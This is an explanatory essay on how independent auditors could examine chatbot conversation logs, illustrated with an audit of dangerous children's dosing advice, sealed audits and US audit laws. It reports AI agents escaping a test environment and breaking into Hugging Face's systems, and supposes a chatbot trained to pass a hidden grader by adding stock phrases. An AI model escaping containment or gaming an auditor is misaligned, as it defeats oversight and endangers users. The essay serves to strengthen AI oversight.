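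No one knows how many people would react this way. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week, after a year of publicity about the New York Times case, so disclosure to a court evidently didn't drive most users away. But that total doesn't show what they have stopped typing. Regulators could check whether users ask fewer sensitive questions after an inquiry is announced, using only counts from the company, not the text of conversations. They could also tell users beforehand how many conversations they will examine, who will read them and which authorities will never receive them.

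## Independent auditors and sealed access

An independent auditor is neither the company under test nor part of a government, so it avoids the main objections to having either of them hold the conversations. How much risk it adds depends on how it gets access. An auditor who takes a copy could reread a parent's question about ibuprofen for years, while one who visits the developer's offices might read it once, and one who submits a query and receives only the result would never see it.

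| Test | Auditor holds a copy | Auditor visits the developer | Auditor sends in a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Can redo any analysis without asking, but may need the developer for newer logs | Works on terms the developer has accepted | Relies on the developer for the data |
| Security | Creates a second copy that can leak | Text stays put, but a few outsiders read it | Little can leak if the answers are short |
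| Competence | Can have doctors read conversations and replay them with several companies' models | Can follow up surprises and question staff, but has little time | Learns only what the question covers |
| Accountability | Users have one more organisation to trace and complain to | Users rarely learn of the visit | Anyone can inspect the question if the auditor publishes it |

The value of an auditor's visit depends on its terms. This year AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public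 information from the report. On those terms, an auditor of medical advice could read the parent's log but couldn't ask the model the question again, and the company could remove the failure rate from the report.

### What more data can buy

Companies and auditors usually argue about how far an auditor may look inside a model. Goyal and colleagues measured when more data can make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, as stand-ins for auditors, and varied the probe's size, its access to the tested model, and the number of queries or transcripts it had. For the second and third tasks below, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random bad response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

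| Task | Effect of more data | Effect of seeing inside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 between 4 and 100 queries, except with small probes | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 |
| Detect that a developer has passed off the response to a different input | None if the auditor saw only final answers; otherwise useful up to about 100 queries | Score rose by about 0.19 in total |
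| Detect lies by large language models | Score rose by 0.17 between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, or by 0.06 if the auditor could also see inside | Score rose by 0.13 with one internal layer, and little with more |

The data were not real users' conversations, so applying the findings to chat logs is partly guesswork. The rate of dangerous doses is an average over answers, like the difference between two groups in the first task. An auditor who wants that rate should probably negotiate for more conversations before asking to see the model's internals.

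The second task was to detect cheating, in which a developer substitutes one response for another. An auditor who saw only final answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. This result comes from tiny yes-or-no classifiers, and a substituted paragraph of medical advice would presumably be easier to detect. Still, a developer could cheat by sending an auditor answers from a safer model than the one parents use.

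With the most data and full access, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Adding more transcripts of the familiar kind usually made the score on other kinds slightly worse. Similarly, an auditor who tuned a grader on thousands of questions about adults' medicines might still miss the danger to a child with kidney disease.

### Auditors have secrets too

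An auditor may have a hidden test set to protect from the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most plans for outside access protect only the developer. They define the problem with four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. There is a *mutual privacy problem* when

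P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. In an audit of dosing advice, the auditor needs the company's logs and the chatbot's hidden instructions. The company wants proof that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the test.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran differently during them. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test in this way, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout. Evaluators also have little power to demand secrecy, since a company that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

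One objection to secret audits is that they are hard for anyone to check. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without publishing their tests. Another objection is that developers can help evaluators who share their methods. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but think giving evaluators more information about the model would bring many of the same benefits, with less harm to their independence.

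The paper is about models and test questions, so it covers only two parties, the company and the auditor. Chat logs add the users, who may want privacy from both. A company and an auditor could agree on terms that protect all their own secrets but still let strangers read what a parent wrote about their child.

### How a sealed audit works

A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it is entitled to know, but both sides would have to trust the same person. A *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated part of a computer, can do part of this job. It hides the data inside it from outsiders and can prove which code it ran. In this proof, called *attestation*, the chip signs a hash of the code it has loaded, which would expose any change to that code.

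An open-source prototype from 2026, known as auditor in a box, runs an openly available language model inside such an environment. An audit of advice on children's medicines could work like this:

1. The company and the auditor write a plan that sets out the inputs, each step of the computation and the permitted output. Both sign it.
2. Both check the attestation, to confirm that the box has loaded the code they signed.
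3. The company encrypts all of October's conversations about children's medicines so that only the box can read them. The auditor encrypts the doctors' rubric in the same way.
4. Code in the box draws 10,000 conversations at random. The model reads each one, including anything the parent said about kidney disease an hour earlier, and marks the chatbot's answer as dangerous or not.
5. Ordinary code, which can't improvise as a model might, adds up the marks and releases the total.

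The company may worry that a rubric it can't read will include questions about trade secrets. One of the prototype's example plans deals with a similar problem by having the model first check a hidden query against a published policy. The box runs the query only if the policy allows it.

The output could be just a yes or no on whether more than 1% of answers were dangerous, so even a model that misbehaved could leak only one bit per run. Totals give the auditor more information, but a series of them can expose someone. Suppose the box reports 118 dangerous answers in the country and then 117 outside one town. Neither number identifies anyone, but the difference shows that one person in the town received a dangerous answer. The plan therefore has to limit the whole series of questions as well as each output.

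The prototype has run example plans from start to finish on real hardware. It is still a demonstration, and its developers are looking for people to try it on a problem they care about.

### Where a sealed audit can fail

Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from these environments through flaws in the processor or side effects of the computation, such as its timing. Physical access to the machine gives them more ways to try. The rubric is therefore safer on a machine at a neutral site than on one in the company's data centre, but using a neutral site means the encrypted logs have to leave the company.

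A more ordinary problem is that the judging model makes mistakes, like the graders in replay studies, and here nobody can look over its shoulder. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 answers are really dangerous. The model catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 safe answers, or about 100. The box reports 118, which is about six times the true number. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them:

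(1.18% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) ≈ 0.2%

But if the model wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and the auditor assumes 0.9%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.31%, about 50% higher than the true rate. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, doctors would have to label about 38,000 safe answers, nearly four times the number of answers in the audit.

It would be much easier to send a doctor to the company to read the 118 flagged conversations and search a sample of the others for missed dangers. Most of the 10,000 families would keep their privacy, and a person would have checked every failure in the final count.

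The prototype's designers propose letting the company appeal against a flag by giving the box more context. The company might show that the parent had mentioned a doctor's instructions in another conversation. This would remove some false alarms, but the company has no reason to point out dangerous answers that the model missed, so appeals can only lower the count. A developer can also run the same open model privately to learn which dangerous answers it misses. The developer might discover that the model passes any answer containing the words "check with your doctor", and train its chatbot to add those words to answers that give a dangerous dose.

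Attestation proves which code ran, but not whether the company supplied all the conversations. Donated chats offer a partial check. If the company left out 20% of October's conversations on the subject, and the auditor has 20 donated ones that should be there, the chance that all 20 are present is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The company mustn't know who the donors are, or it could deliberately include their conversations. The check would also miss a gap that affected only people unlike the donors.

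A sealed audit measures only what its plan specifies, and this is the hardest limitation to fix. A count of dangerous doses won't reveal that the chatbot has begun inventing phone numbers for kidney clinics. The prototype's designers would combine the box with visits. An auditor would spend time inside the company, turn the best questions into sealed checks that might each release one bit a week, and return periodically to look for new problems and confirm that the checks still covered the real product. This seems better than either method alone, because visitors can notice unexpected problems and the box can keep running checks after they leave.

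### Clean rooms and transparency reports

CDT recommended simpler arrangements in 2024. One was a *clean room*, where outsiders analyse data in a secure, monitored environment without access to the raw text. This is easier to set up than a sealed box, but the outsiders have to trust whoever runs the room. CDT wanted companies to try it but warned that it might not protect users well enough. It also suggested that companies run queries on researchers' behalf, that neutral third parties approve researchers and projects, and that companies have no final say over what researchers publish.

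In August 2024, CDT knew of no AI company that had shared usage data with outside researchers. Anthropic has since used a version of company-run queries in its studies with Stanford, Oxford and METR. No AI company appears to have voluntarily opened a clean room for its chat logs. The controlled access that OpenAI gives the newspapers suing it is somewhat similar, but a court ordered it, and the newspapers' side can read the conversations.

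CDT also proposed *transparency reports* on how people use chatbots in risky fields such as health. A company can publish common uses, as OpenAI does with its monthly figures on topics, or it can answer questions from experts. For example, if someone fell seriously ill after taking a chatbot's advice about a disease, health officials could ask how often people use the chatbot to diagnose that disease. Companies have done more of the first than the second, but the second would be more useful to officials because they would choose the questions.

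Reports are cheap to produce and expose few people, but they leave the company in control of the evidence. CDT judged that an early Microsoft report was largely marketing language and statistics without context. CDT also thought such reports were better suited to describing what users ask than how a chatbot answers, because answers vary with the details of the question. On that view, a company might report how many parents ask about ibuprofen but not how many get a dangerous reply. This now seems too cautious, since OpenAI already publishes rates for other kinds of bad responses. It could do the same for dosing advice and let an auditor check the figure.

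### What health records can teach

Researchers in England already study private records without seeing them. OpenSAFELY, a platform created in 2020 for research on COVID-19, covers the GP records of more than 50 million people. A researcher writes code and tests it on dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the code in the data centres where the records are already stored, which belong to the companies that supply GPs' software. Trained staff check the results for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them. The platform also keeps a public log of the code it runs. An early study used the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most at risk of dying from COVID-19.

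Chat logs are harder to study this way because they lack the standard codes for illnesses and prescriptions that GP records contain. With GP records, a researcher can count the children with chronic kidney disease whose doctors prescribed ibuprofen, and another researcher who runs the same analysis will get the same number. No code marks a chatbot's answer as dangerous, so a model has to classify each conversation, which brings back the errors that inflated the count from 20 to 118. Realistic dummy conversations are also much harder to produce than a dummy table, so an auditor would have more trouble testing the method in advance.

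The hosts' interests also differ, because a study that finds a medicine dangerous doesn't harm the company that stores the GP records, whereas an AI company would be hosting an investigation of its own product. GP records may also show whether a child later developed kidney damage, while the parent's chat probably ends with the chatbot's answer.

The public log would still work well here. If auditors published every query they ran on the conversation logs, users could object to any that were too intrusive, and other researchers could spot any that were badly designed. Auditors could delay publishing their rubrics until they had finished using them.

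### Who appoints and pays American auditors

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. A law signed in July requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

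The Illinois auditors will check whether companies follow their own plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to cause mass casualties. They could do that thoroughly without reading any health conversations. The developer also hires the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill set conditions for independence, including on financial ties. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

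California has focused on who may do the auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and the other creates a public registry and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. A newer California proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

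The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced AI models. It was introduced in the U.S. House in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI backs parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the company's first endorsement of a federal audit requirement.

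The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the state measures, expects auditors to protect their reputations as accounting firms do. It points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a stronger remedy, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer couldn't then pick a lenient auditor or drop one who found too much. But joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, and companies with the most to hide would have little reason to join. Lawmakers could make it compulsory for the largest developers. They would also have to give the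 assigned auditors a right to query the chat logs, because without that access auditors can't find out how often a company's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to parents.
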